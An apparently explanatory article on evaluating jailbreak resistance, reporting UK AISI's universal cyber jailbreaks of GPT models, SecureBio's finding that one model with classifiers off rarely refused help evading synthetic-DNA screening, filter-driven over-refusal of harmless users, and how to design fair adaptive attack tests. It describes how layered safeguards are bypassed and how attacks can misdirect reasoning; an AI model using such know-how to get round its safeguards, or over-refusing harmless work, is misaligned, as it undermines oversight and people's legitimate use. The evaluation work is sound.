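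Jailbreak resistance can decline from one model version to the next. Citing the models' system card, Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that OpenAI saw regressions in jailbreak resistance and adjusted the models' refusal boundaries for high-risk requests. He describes the problem as partly mitigated. GPT-5.2 Instant had also done worse than its predecessor, GPT-5.1 Instant, on the filtered StrongREJECT set. OpenAI attributed some of that drop to grading errors and the rest to a real decline on requests about illicit activity. The thinking version of GPT-5.2 improved on its predecessor in the same test.

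### What expert attackers found

Experts at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, attacked GPT-5.5 and found a universal jailbreak that produced prohibited cyber content for every malicious query OpenAI had supplied, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. The jailbreak also worked when the model was acting as an agent over several turns. The test covered OpenAI's additional safeguards as well as the model, and they did not prevent the jailbreak.

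UK AISI also found universal cyber jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 before its release, according to the security company Penligent's account of the model's system card. It found them in every round of testing, some within hours. The jailbreaks kept working through long tasks such as searching for software vulnerabilities. The jailbroken model also seemed to keep its full ability on public hacking benchmarks, which matters because a jailbreak that garbles the model's work is much less useful to an attacker.

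OpenAI reproduced the reported attacks and mitigated them before release, but UK AISI expected further testing to uncover similar ones.

These results come from skilled testers working on one subject, cybersecurity. Ordinary users would probably need longer, and a company that watches accounts might ban them before they succeeded. But the results show that a model with a high refusal rate on prepared prompts can still be vulnerable to a method that defeats nearly all its refusals in a subject area.

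### Which layer stops the attack

A deployed system's resistance to jailbreaks cannot be credited to safety reasoning alone. OpenAI lists three layers of defence: refusals trained into the model, classifiers that check for misuse while the system runs, and later detection and disruption of threats. A blocked jailbreak may have got past the model's trained refusals and been stopped by a classifier.

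SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) shows that a full system's results can hide how rarely the model itself refuses. SecureBio, an independent evaluator, asked the model for help evading the checks that companies run on synthetic DNA orders. With all production safeguards on, the system refused every request throughout the assessment. With the biology classifiers off, the first version SecureBio received refused only 2.1% of requests, whereas GPT-6 Astra had refused all of them in the same condition.

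The 2.1% figure somewhat overstates the danger, because in some cases the model replaced the high-risk material with something harmless before helping. SecureBio points out that this help could still apply to harmful material.

SecureBio reported the problem on October 30, 2026, and received updated configurations on November 6. The new version refused 100% of the requests with the classifiers off. SecureBio says the variants it tested share one underlying model checkpoint, so the change probably came from the safeguards and not from a difference in reasoning ability. The requests were undisguised, so this tested the separate layers rather than jailbreak resistance. But jailbreaks can bypass classifiers, and developers sometimes turn classifiers off for trusted users, which can leave a weak inner layer as the only defence.

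Anthropic openly relies on safeguards outside the model. Its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) states that the two are the same underlying model. Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is open to everyone, while organisations must apply to use Mythos. Anthropic describes the cybersecurity classifiers of the earlier Fable 5 as AI systems that accompany the model and block dangerous uses.

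When a jailbreak of Fable 5 led the US government to impose export controls, Anthropic's response included a new classifier. Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that the classifier blocks that technique in over 99% of cases. This improvement comes from the classifier, so it doesn't show how well the model reasons about safety, and it covers only one known technique.

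In September 2026, Anthropic reported no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for Fable 5.1, though less severe ones may exist. In Anthropic's tests, Mythos 5.1 rarely refused harmless requests on sensitive subjects, but it gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models. It handled harmful requests better with the safety instructions in the system prompt used on Anthropic's website, so its scores depend partly on the prompt.

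Outer safeguards can also cause over-refusal. When Fable 5's filters were triggered, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes early Anthropic data showing that more than 95% of sessions had no such fallback. The data mix harmful and harmless sessions, so they don't give an over-refusal rate, but most of the affected users may well have been harmless. If 4% of sessions triggered a fallback and one session in 1,000 was malicious, at most one in 40 of the affected sessions would be malicious.

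Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that Anthropic later loosened the filters to reduce false alarms, cutting biology blocks by about 85% while still barring work with both beneficial and harmful uses in fields such as virology. Users would have had far more of their biology questions answered, whether or not the model's own reasoning had changed.

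Testing a model without its outer layers only partly shows why it resists jailbreaks. The GPT-6 Astra system card says that reasoning helps models follow safety policies and resist attempts to bypass them, but it also credits new robustness training for Astra's improvement. The tests do not separate the effects of the two. GPT-5.6 Sol was also a reasoning model, so the presence of reasoning can't by itself explain why Astra did better.

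Some of a system's resistance to jailbreaks may also come from a separate monitor that reasons, even if the main model's reasoning contributes little. OpenAI's safety monitors are reasoning models, and in an earlier collaboration OpenAI gave UK AISI access to their chain of thought.

### What a fair adaptive test would need

To isolate the effect of reasoning, researchers would need to train at least two versions of one model on the same requests and include safety reasoning in the training data for only one. A third condition, in which the model trained with safety reasoning must answer without writing a trace, would separate what it learned in training from what it gains by thinking before it answers. RECAP's developers trained a matched control, but their adaptive attacks resembled RECAP's training.

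The attacker should start from scratch against each version, with the same budget. Otherwise, one version may look stronger only because the attacker practised on the other.

Nasr and colleagues argue that the attacker should know how the defence works and have ample computing power. For a reasoning-based defence, the attacker should know the safety policy the model learned, and should see the reasoning trace wherever real users could read it. Some attacks should also try to lengthen, shorten or misdirect the reasoning. UK AISI's work with OpenAI shows that a developer can provide this kind of access. OpenAI gave the institute internal policy guidance on biological misuse and versions of the models with some guardrails removed, and switched off individual protections for tests.

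Nasr and colleagues set a strict standard, under which a defence is not robust if any adaptive attack defeats it. This is reasonable for a claim of security, but a company may still value a defence that increases the time needed for a jailbreak from minutes to days. Tests should therefore also report the number of attempts, the time and the computing power that each success required. They should use human attackers as well as automated ones. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, human attackers succeeded in every scenario of a comparison in which the fixed attack succeeded in none.

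If all *n* independent attempts to jailbreak a model fail, the true success rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. After 300 failures, that upper limit is 1%, and at that rate an attacker with 100 tries would have a better-than-even chance of succeeding at least once. To rule out a rate above 0.1%, testers need about 3,000 failures with no successes, and even then the result covers only the attacks they tried.

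Researchers should also test each version on a matching set of harmless requests, with the same disguises and settings, to reveal blanket refusals. People should check the apparent successes, as Nasr and colleagues did. The researchers should run the whole test first on the model alone and then with its outer safeguards on.

Of the tests of deployed models described here, OpenAI's multi-turn test of GPT-6 Astra meets the most of these conditions. It removes the outer safeguards, uses adaptive attackers that were not used in training, and reports results by number of attempts. It does not compare Astra with a version trained without safety reasoning.
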